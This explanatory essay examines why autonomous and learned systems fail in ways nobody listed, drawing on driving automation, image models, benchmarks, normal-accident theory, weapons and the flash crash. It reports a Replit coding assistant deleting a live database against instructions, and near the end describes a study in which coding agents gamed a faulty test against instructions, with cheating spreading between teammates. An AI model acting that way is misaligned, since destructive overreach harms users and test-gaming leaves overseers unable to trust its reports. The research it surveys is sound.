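# Why autonomous systems may fail unpredictably, and how human-factors research can set the balance between machine autonomy and human control

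## What it means for a machine's failure to be predictable

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in a changing environment without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, some drones, and software agents that edit code or manage databases. Most now contain learned components, whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. For more than a decade, engineers, military scientists and arms-control researchers have argued that such machines will sometimes fail in ways nobody listed beforehand, and that people must therefore keep making some of the decisions. Working out which ones is a task for human factors, a field that studies how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and applies the findings to design.

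In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asks what "predictable" means for military AI, a field where nearly everyone agrees that predictability is vital. An ordinary modern car can help answer that question because it can contain three very different machines: wheel bearings that wear, power windows that follow a short program, and a driving system with learned components.

### Rules, learned behaviour and two senses of autonomy

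A power-window controller is automation in the old sense. It follows a written rule that the motor reverses if the closing glass meets resistance, and it does little else. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes automated systems, which are governed by fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which select actions based on some assessment of their surroundings. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, sets a further requirement that an autonomous system should respond to situations its designers neither programmed nor anticipated.

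Developers built the part of the driving system that recognises pedestrians differently, by collecting pictures, labelling the people in them, and adjusting a very large number of parameters until the outputs matched the labels. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, reserves the term "AI model" for constructs that human knowledge does not completely define. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, prefer that wording to the EU AI Act's, under which any sufficiently complex set of rules might qualify as AI. The parameters determine how the system responds to any given image, but there is no description of that behaviour that a person could read and check.

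Learning and autonomy are separate properties. A camera that reads speed-limit signs and shows the limit on the dashboard has a learned component but almost no autonomy. A driving system built entirely from hand-written rules would still be autonomous.

"Autonomy" also has two meanings, which people confuse. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, from self-sufficiency, which is the ability to cope alone. If a car could manage the whole commute but its maker requires the driver to watch the road throughout, the car has more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. Bradshaw and colleagues call the result under-reliance, and their example is the early Mars rovers, which a large team of NASA engineers micromanaged because a failure would have cost so much. The opposite problem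 is over-trust, as when an owner leaves a car to drive through snow it cannot handle.

Writers on software agents also distinguish autonomy from capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far designers intend an agent to operate without its user, and treat it as a design decision that need not follow capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe an approval procedure at ExxonMobil based on this distinction. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, which limits what it may be allowed to do. Within that limit, they then decide what to allow, given how bad the agent's errors would be and whether anyone could reverse them. In this second step they grant authority, the right to decide and act without another's consent. Yet most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability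 benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

The usual scale of automation for cars has six levels, defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car, which do not count towards its level. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. At Levels 3 to 5 the system performs the complete driving task. A Level 3 system still needs a person who will take over on request. A Level 4 system needs nobody within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speed, hours) it is designed for. Level 5 has no such limits. The levels describe how driving is divided between person and car but do not measure how well the car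 drives, so a Level 4 shuttle that circles one car park may be less capable than a Level 2 saloon.

### Four things to predict about a failure

Much of computing uses the definition of failure from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and the different ways it can do so are the system's failure modes. A failure need not hurt anyone. Safety engineers use the word "hazard" for a system state, such as driving too close to the car in front, that can lead to harm in some conditions.

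One can try to predict what kind of failure will happen, when and where it will happen, how often such failures occur, or what the consequences will be. Being able to predict one of these does not guarantee being able to predict the others. An insurer may know how many cars per thousand will crash next year but not which ones. A mechanic who knows exactly how a part breaks may not know how often it does.

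Kind is the hardest of the four to define, because it depends on how finely the list divides failures. "The car hits something" covers nearly every collision, but is too broad to give an engineer much to design against. "The car fails to brake for a person" is better. An engineer could test "the car fails to brake for a person carrying a large mirror", but nobody is likely to list that failure before it happens. When people say that a failure was of an unforeseen kind, they mean that the list had no entry specific enough to act on beforehand.

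Two cars might each get stuck at junctions one time in five, the first always at the same fifth of the junctions in town and the second at any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that separates such cases. The system attempts each task many times to give a success rate *p* for that task, and its score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. For the first car, *p* is 1 or 0 at every junction, so the score is 1. For the second, *p* is 0.8 at every junction, so the score is 0.6², or 0.36. Both cars have an average success rate of 80 per cent, but a driver could plan a route around the first one's bad junctions.

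Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to agents built on 15 language models, and found that two years of gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. They deliberately left severity out of their overall score, because a system that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would look fine on average. One of their examples is a coding assistant made by the company Replit, which deleted a live database against instructions, a failure that would count the same as a badly formatted answer in a plain count of failures.

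### A bearing, a window and a driving system

Wheel bearings are among the best-understood machine parts. *Bearing damage analysis*, by the bearing maker SKF, lists the six classes of failure in the international standard ISO 15243 (fatigue, wear, corrosion, electrical erosion, plastic deformation, and cracking). In SKF's own investigations, abrasive wear accounted for the largest share of failures, at 26 per cent. The consequences are fairly mild, at least when someone is paying attention, since most bearings are taken out of service because they vibrate or make a noise.

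It is harder to predict when a particular bearing will fail. Another maker's guide, NSK's *Dynamic Load Ratings and Fatigue Life*, explains that bearings of the same design, material and processing, running under the same conditions, still differ greatly in how long they last. Engineers therefore calculate a life for the population. The basic rating life, L10, is the number of revolutions that 90 per cent of identical bearings will complete before fatigue makes their surfaces flake. Nobody can tell in advance which bearings will be in the other 10 per cent. For a ball bearing, L10 is (C/P)³ million revolutions, where C is the bearing's load rating and P is the load it carries. If C is five times P, L10 is 125 million revolutions, or about 250,000 kilometres for a car wheel that turns roughly 500 times per kilometre. Halving the load makes L10 eight times as long.

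Even for bearings, the calculated failure rate is incomplete, because the standard behind the formula, ISO's *Rolling bearings* (2007), does not cover the influence of wear, corrosion and electrical erosion. By SKF's figures, failures of these kinds make up at least 54 per cent of those its investigators identified. All the kinds of failure are listed, but the best-known equation covers only a minority of failures, and garages rely on experience and inspection for the rest.

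The power window fails differently, by violating a written requirement. The American safety standard for power windows limits how hard a closing window may squeeze, and one clause requires the window to reverse before it exerts 100 newtons on a test rod. In 2022 Tesla recalled more than a million cars because their windows could violate the standard. According to TimesLIVE's *Tesla recalls more than a million vehicles to update software* (2022), employees noticed during product tests that the response to pinching varied more than they expected, and further testing showed that it fell short of the requirements. Tesla knew of no injuries. The company's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, explains that a window might press too hard and then retract too little, and that a software update would recalibrate it. Regulators had foreseen this kind of failure well enough to legislate against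 it. The standard did not keep the fault off the road, but because of it, whether the windows had failed could be established by measurement.

No complete measurement of this kind exists for the driving system. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) consider how to specify pedestrian recognition. People recognise pedestrians partly by rules and partly by similarity to examples, and nobody has managed to write a complete specification of the category. Developers use machine learning for the task because they lack that specification. For the same reason, the task is a poor fit for ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, which assumes that engineers have stated the safety requirements completely and can check each stage of the work against them. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the standard's checking methods by how strongly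 it recommends them and found that about half, by weight, do not apply without a specification. Training pictures cannot replace a specification, which would cover every case that fits its terms and not only the cases pictured.

The driving system can still fail. Avižienis and colleagues allowed that a service may fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, and *Safe AI* (2022) calls the difference between the function people intend and the one they specify a "semantic gap". If a car brakes hard on a motorway in response to a picture of a child on the back of a van, the drivers behind it will call that a failure, even if no document forbade it. People often recognise such failures only after the event, by comparing what happened with what they wanted.

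We can predict how often self-driving cars will crash even if we cannot predict each crash. Anyone with enough kilometres on record can calculate the number of crashes per million kilometres without knowing their causes, and the figure will hold as long as the roads, weather and software stay much the same.

### The person who remains, and the argument

When designers could not provide for every case, they have mostly left a person to handle the rest. The Air Force report uses the word brittleness to describe automation that works well in the situations its designers had in mind but needs human help in others. In supervisory control, the most common arrangement, the machine performs a whole function while a person sets its goals and steps in as needed. A driver who watches the road while a Level 2 car steers does a version of this job. The job requires situation awareness, which means understanding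 what is happening now and what will happen next.

Human factors developed around such jobs. Bradshaw and colleagues date the field to about the First World War, when industrial designers began to take the operator into account. During and just after the Second World War, researchers tried to systematically identify what people and machines each do well. This work led to function allocation, the decision about which tasks go to the person, the machine, or both.

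The case for keeping people involved with learned systems then runs as follows.

1. Nobody has fully specified learned behaviour. Developers supply examples and a measure of success, and the training process settles the rest.
2. The world presents situations that are absent from the training data and from the tests.
3. So some failures will be of kinds that nobody listed.
4. So safety cannot rest on a list of failures alone.
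5. Someone must therefore decide what people keep control of.

The two premises are independent. Nolte and colleagues insist that an open world causes problems for every driving system, even one written entirely in rules, because its developers cannot foresee every situation. Opaque parameters and patchy training data are further problems, specific to AI. Replacing the pedestrian recogniser with hand-written code, if that were possible, would deal with the first premise, but the system could still meet situations its developers had not foreseen.

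The argument concerns kinds of failure, not their rates. A fleet of cars could have a known and accepted crash rate and still crash in a way nobody had anticipated. Whether an acceptable failure rate is enough reason to use a system depends partly on the consequences, since a rare, unanticipated failure could do far more harm in a weapon than in a parking shuttle.

The argument for human control also assumes that when the machine meets a case its designers missed, a person would notice in time and handle it better. An incomplete list shows only that the machine will meet such cases. UNIDIR's 2016 paper makes the argument about unforeseen failure as strongly as any, but it casts doubt on this assumption and suggests that teams of people and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

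## How learned behaviour produces failures nobody listed

A learned component can pass every test its developers set and still fail in use. Researchers have identified several causes. The most familiar is distribution shift, in which the situations a system encounters later differ from those in its training data.

### Unfamiliar buses and ink marks

In March 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. The automation researcher Missy Cummings describes the crash in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's laser scanner had detected the bus correctly, but the model's estimate overrode that reading. Many experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with laser, radar and cameras. Cummings adds that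 a good model can go out of date as new kinds of scooter appear or a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

Experiments give an idea of how much accuracy a system can lose after a shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50, then a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified 75.9 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 19.7 per cent of heavily pixelated versions and 9.1 per cent of versions with badly distorted contrast. BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection, classified 86.2 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, 55.5 per cent of the pixelated versions and 46.2 per cent of those with distorted contrast. Scale helped a good deal, but BiT still lost much of its accuracy on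 pictures that people can mostly recognise.

Shortcut learning is a different problem, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was good evidence of cancer in the training pictures. A clinic would want to use the software before any doctor had marked the skin, when there would be no ink. An ordinary test could not reveal the problem, because developers usually test a model on pictures held back from the same collection. Those pictures have ink on them too, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse.

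### When the data leave the answer open

The ink was a defect in the data, and any model trained on those pictures would tend to rely on it. D'Amour and colleagues focused on cases where the data contain nothing misleading but do not determine how the model should behave elsewhere. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform equally well on data held back from training. Which one the developers get then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters.

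D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic. In a standard model, the disease spreads at a rate β per day and people stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Data from those weeks are enough to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.25 per day, β = 0.5 with D = 4 fits the data as well as β = 0.35 with D = 10. But the model predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 36 per cent in the second. More extreme pairs fit just as well, and the paper shows two forecasts whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

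Image recognition has the same problem. The ResNet-50 figures above are averages over 50 copies, which the researchers trained identically except for the random seed. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted little or nothing about its accuracy on pixelated ones.

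The researchers also trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. They compared the calibration of two copies, that is, how well the probabilities each gave matched the actual frequency of disease. Calibration was nearly identical for every type of camera in the training data but markedly different for a type that was absent from it. A hospital with that type of camera could not have used the standard test results to choose between the two copies. Retraining a model can therefore change how it fails even if its test score stays the same.

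These networks are small by current standards, and the evidence on whether today's large models differ as much is mixed. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' judgements with those of people in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from rival companies, tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. But *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which gave six leading models visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops, found only weak overlap in which puzzles they solved. Neither project retrained one model with different seeds, which would test the question directly.

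### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in one large family of networks, confidence tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs. This makes a model that fails on such inputs more dangerous than it would be if its confidence dropped.

A ReLU network consists of many simple units. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each input to the network turns some units on, meaning their output is positive, and leaves the rest off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network reduces to a linear formula, in which the score for each class is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. Each pattern applies in one region of the input space. There are finitely many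 regions because there are finitely many units, and each region is convex, so a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves the point α*x* outwards from the origin along a straight ray. Each region is convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

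In that last region, the score of the leading class is α(*v*·*x*) + *a*, where *v* is its list of weights and *a* its constant. A rival class has the score α(*w*·*x*) + *b*. The gap between them is

α(*v* − *w*)·*x* + (*a* − *b*).

The first part grows in proportion to α unless *v*·*x* and *w*·*x* are equal, while the second is fixed. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which they consider a very mild condition. Ties then occur only in a negligible set of directions.

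Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, the higher-scoring class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), and each additional class adds a similar term to the denominator. If the gap is 0.5α, the confidence is 73 per cent at α = 2, 99.3 per cent at α = 10 and 99.995 per cent at α = 20. As α grows, the confidence tends to 1 whatever the input was. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers would therefore accept these answers.

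The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but the effect still appears in them. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled them up until the network classified them with 99.9 per cent confidence. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median factor was only 1.5. When the researchers then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network still classified 98.7 per cent of the images with more than 95 per cent confidence.

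They also tried to fix this by including noise in the training and penalising confident answers to it. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5 per cent to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, and the error rate on real photographs did not rise. Confidence fell from 80 to 26 per cent on pictures of house numbers but stayed at about 74 per cent on pictures of classrooms, although the network had seen neither in training. The remedy worked best on inputs that looked least like the training photographs, but a car is more likely to meet things that closely resemble its training images.

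Hein and colleagues also proved that some other kinds of classifier have appropriately low confidence far from their training data. The theorem on piecewise linear networks does not cover language models, which are not piecewise linear because their attention layers multiply inputs together. How well a language model's confidence predicts its errors has to be measured.

### Whether more capable models fail more predictably

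AI systems improved greatly between these papers and late 2026, but even the best models were still unreliable on some simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 per cent when the scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across the exam.

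These scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the exam was built from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months.

Better models seem to be more consistent on some tasks. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on changes in land seen in satellite images, each model attempted 226 questions three times. The six leading models were right on some tries and wrong on others for 11 to 28 of the questions, and the weaker GPT-6 Luna for 100. GPT-6 Astra was right about 81 per cent of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, about 104 questions would have had mixed results, but only 18 did. It got 34 questions wrong on all three tries, and those account for roughly four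 fifths of its wrong answers. A user who had seen it fail one of those 34 questions could have predicted that it would fail again, even without knowing why.

Rabanser and colleagues report less encouraging results. They had agents run each task five times, with the models' adjustable randomness switched off where possible, and the results still varied a good deal between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because a model that fails every time is also consistent. The agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

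In the same study, agents reported after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, so when they report 80 per cent confidence, they succeed closer to 80 per cent of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and nobody could use its reports to find the failures. To make that possible, the agent must report higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination has generally improved on simulated customer service but not on a set of varied research tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models they tested, from mid-2026.

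Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent errors from erratic ones. They use a standard identity from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a system's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour scatters around that average. Suppose two cars should keep to the middle of a lane. One always drives 30 centimetres left of the middle, while the other drives 30 centimetres left of it half the time and 30 centimetres right of it the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 900 square centimetres, which is all bias for the first car and all variance for the second. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", so the first car scores 0 and the second scores 1.

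The researchers applied similar measures to several models from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty did not fully explain this, because when the researchers divided the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, the errors in the longer half were more incoherent even though the two halves were about equally accurate. Model size had a less uniform effect. Within one family of models, larger versions made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

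Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. It is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it affects what a developer can do. Averaging several answers to the same question cuts variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged, but this helps little when an agent's actions cannot be undone. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that a badly chosen training objective would show up as bias.

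Some weaknesses also persist as models get better overall. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy at counting stayed between 4.6 and 27.5 per cent even as overall scores rose, and in an earlier round every model had failed 61.8 per cent of the counting questions. On the July 2026 puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Engineers who know these results can better predict where a model will fail, and would not let a vision model count things unsupervised. But few people would have guessed at these gaps from the models' performance in mathematics or programming, so researchers had to test for them specifically.

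### Cummings's case from self-driving cars

Cummings became senior safety adviser to the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Her 2023 *IEEE Spectrum* article draws five lessons from self-driving cars for AI in general. One is that AI's failure modes are hard to predict because no collection of training examples can cover every possibility. The same car may behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun is at a different angle.

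Cummings's best example is phantom braking, in which a car suddenly brakes hard for no obvious reason. She says nobody had anticipated it. It has affected cars from many manufacturers, and in May 2022 NHTSA wrote to Tesla about 758 complaints. Experts at first blamed the drivers behind for following too closely. The cause was still unknown when she wrote.

In another of Cummings's cases, from June 2022, a Cruise car began a left turn across the path of an oncoming Toyota Prius, then stopped in the middle of the junction. Its software had predicted that the Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius went straight on and hit the Cruise car, and passengers in both were injured. In *Deploying AI*, an undated set of slides, Cummings quotes a defence of the car's behaviour, that it chose the option with the least potential for a serious collision. She regards the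 crash as evidence that probability estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.

Her examples do not all support the claim about prediction equally well. Phantom braking was a new and specific kind of failure. The left turn and the bus crash both came from misjudging another vehicle, which any engineer would have listed as a possible failure, though the circumstances surprised people. The cases better fit the milder claim in the slides, that failure modes "can be surprising". Some of her other claims are now out of date. She wrote that such models could not assess whether their own estimates were good enough, but the calibration results of Rabanser and colleagues show that this is no longer true of every such model.

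### Forecasts, abstention and human error

One reply to arguments like hers is that error rates can be forecast very well. Hägele and colleagues explain that a language model's average prediction error falls as a power of its size, *N*^(−α), where α is a fixed exponent. Each tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the error by the same factor, so developers can estimate how well a larger model will do before they train it. Cummings herself relies on a rate when she reports that self-driving cars had roughly twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers.

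Developers can predict a learned system's error rate under familiar conditions. D'Amour and colleagues could have forecast the accuracy of a fifty-first copy of their network on ordinary photographs to within a fraction of a percentage point. Their forecast for pixelated photographs would have been much less precise, and they would have had no figures for a kind of distortion they had never tried. A forecast of the average error also doesn't identify which errors the network will make.

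A model could learn to abstain, or to predict its own errors, so that people need not list the failures in advance. Hein and colleagues made an early attempt by training models on noise, and better calibration is an advance. D'Amour and colleagues point to another method, which uses underspecification. If identically trained copies of a model agree on familiar inputs and disagree on strange ones, their disagreement can serve as a warning. Pairs of their ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on 50.9 per cent of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Developers also build separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs.

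All of these methods catch some failures of kinds that nobody listed, which is a significant point in the reply's favour. But copies that share a mistake will agree on it, and the widespread failures at counting suggest that shared mistakes are common. Because the results on discrimination are uneven, an agent's own report cannot yet be the only check.

People also fail unpredictably, and they sometimes do worse than models. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people correctly judged whether objects in real scenes were within a given distance 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 85.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, although people did better than the untuned models in simulated scenes. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave matching answers to reworded questions about values roughly 85 per cent of the time, while the models did so 90 to 100 per cent of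 the time. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people retried everyday reasoning problems they had got wrong, and their new answers were only moderately consistent with their first ones.

So unpredictability alone is no reason to prefer a human driver. However, Cummings argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer rather than removing it, and that the error can stay hidden until the right conditions occur.

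Human and machine failures still differ in two ways that matter for safety. First, people have long experience of how other people fail, and they have built roads, training and laws around it. They can expect a tired driver to drift out of the lane, but they did not expect phantom braking. Second, errors are likely to be more independent between people than between machines. On 91 per cent of the *FlowBench* questions that two people answered, at least one of them was right. If every car in a fleet runs the same model, a situation that causes one car to fail could cause them all to fail, perhaps on the same day.

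The replies show that the failures of learned systems are not random and can be partly predicted. Error rates are often steady, failures often cluster in particular tasks, and a system's confidence sometimes gives a warning. But developers choose models by how they perform in tests, and models that perform equally well there can behave differently in conditions the tests left out. A model may give no sign that such conditions have arrived. Nobody can therefore show that a list of its failure modes is complete, however rarely it fails, so some safeguards have to work against failures that are not on the list.

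## Failures that arise between parts that each work

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part met its specification. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains that when the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. But the software engineers had taken such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so their program shut off the engines in mid-air. Unlike a skin-lesion classifier that relies on ink, which is itself faulty, the lander failed because its designers missed an interaction between parts that each worked.

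### Complexity and tight coupling

The best-known theory of such interactions is in *Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the accident step by step. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as it should, and then stuck open. Its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. According to UNIDIR's paper, they also disbelieved some of their instruments because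 the readings did not fit how they thought the plant could behave.

Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between parts, so a change in one immediately affects the next. A university is complex, but its mistakes usually spread slowly enough for someone to correct them. A stoppage on a simple assembly line spreads fast, but in an order everyone knows. When a system has both properties, people do not have enough time to work out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable in such systems, even if rare. Such systems are also hard to organise, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires central control.

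Nobody can check every interaction because there are too many. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a chain of more than three. Adding a safeguard adds another part that can interact with the rest. If two seals each fail independently once in a thousand launches, both will fail on the same launch once in a million. On the space shuttle Challenger, however, the failure of the first seal caused the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues add that confidence in the backup helped persuade managers to launch in the cold. Perrow's argument also covers Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, extends the point to AI, where a monitor or automatic fail-safe may itself fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly.

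### Weapons that choose their targets

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applied the theory to autonomous weapons. His central measure is damage potential, the harm a machine could do before a person can correct it. He compares weapons that might all use the same sensor to find enemy radars, and asks what would happen if that sensor mistook friendly radars for hostile ones. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked out. The Harpy, a flying munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself when it hits its first target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired them all. If a person had to approve each shot, they could stop the drone after the first mistake.

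All four weapons have the same kind of failure, but the consequences differ greatly. That part of Scharre's argument doesn't depend on Perrow. His claim that accidents become inevitable over a long enough period is weaker than it sounds, because it is true of anything with a constant risk above zero, even a simple part such as a wheel bearing. If a weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on each mission, the chance of at least one in 10,000 missions is 63 per cent. Perrow's theory matters more for another of Scharre's claims, that designers of a complex system may not know how it will fail or how often.

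UNIDIR thought the opacity of learned components would make hidden interactions harder to find. It also noted that military users have reasons to give up control. A commander who wants to surprise an enemy may choose radio silence over the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down. Maas notes that the theory fits less well where people act slowly on a machine's output, as when a court considers a computer's sentencing advice, because they have time to catch errors.

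### Failing together

Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, according to Scharre. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would behave there. Because the aircraft ran the same software, none could serve as a backup for the others.

Suppose that each of a thousand human drivers has a one in a thousand chance per day of making a certain mistake, independently of the others. Together they will make one such mistake a day on average, and ten or more on about one day in nine million. Now suppose that a thousand driverless cars share a flaw that makes them all fail together on one day in a thousand. The average is still one failure a day, but there will be long periods without any and then a thousand at once.

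The quiet periods also make the rate harder to measure. After 100 days the human drivers would have made about 100 mistakes, enough for a fair estimate. The fleet would have a 90 per cent chance of having made none, and adding more cars with the same software would not improve the estimate.

Real fleets fall between these extremes, because cars on different streets meet different situations. The danger comes from conditions that affect many machines at once, such as a software update or the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco that stranded many of Waymo's driverless taxis. Shared software also has an advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw can correct it in every car, as Tesla did with its windows, whereas nobody can correct a thousand human drivers that way. But the correction comes after the first failure, and Scharre worried that in a war the first failure might involve every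 weapon of one type.

### The flash crash

Machines can also fail together because they react to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. American regulators concluded that the fall began when a program took 20 minutes to complete a large sale that would normally have taken several hours. Fast-trading programs owned by other firms reacted, and prices fell rapidly.

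A simplified market shows how two harmless rules can combine badly. Suppose each minute one firm's program sells one contract for every ten trades in the previous minute. Other firms' programs buy the contracts and resell them to one another, so each contract generates 20 trades. After a minute with 10,000 trades, the first program sells 1,000 contracts, which generate 20,000 trades. It then sells 2,000, which generate 40,000. If each contract generated only five trades, activity would halve every minute instead of doubling. No firm could discover the danger by testing its own program, because the outcome depends on both the number of contracts sold and the number of trades each one generates, and competitors rarely share their algorithms.

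The causes of the crash are still in dispute. Scharre recounts that the U.S. Justice Department charged a London trader with market manipulation in 2015, and that a senior regulator held him significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Other researchers found several causes at once. Scharre considers it clear that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price drops too quickly. In Perrow's terms, these loosen the coupling by giving people time to think. Sudden falls still happen, and on one day in August 2015 exchanges halted trading more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that a war has no regulator who could call a pause.

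### Cheating that spreads between agents

Software agents now work in teams and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on how this changes their behaviour. About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by deliberately writing code that returned the wrong answer.

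When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

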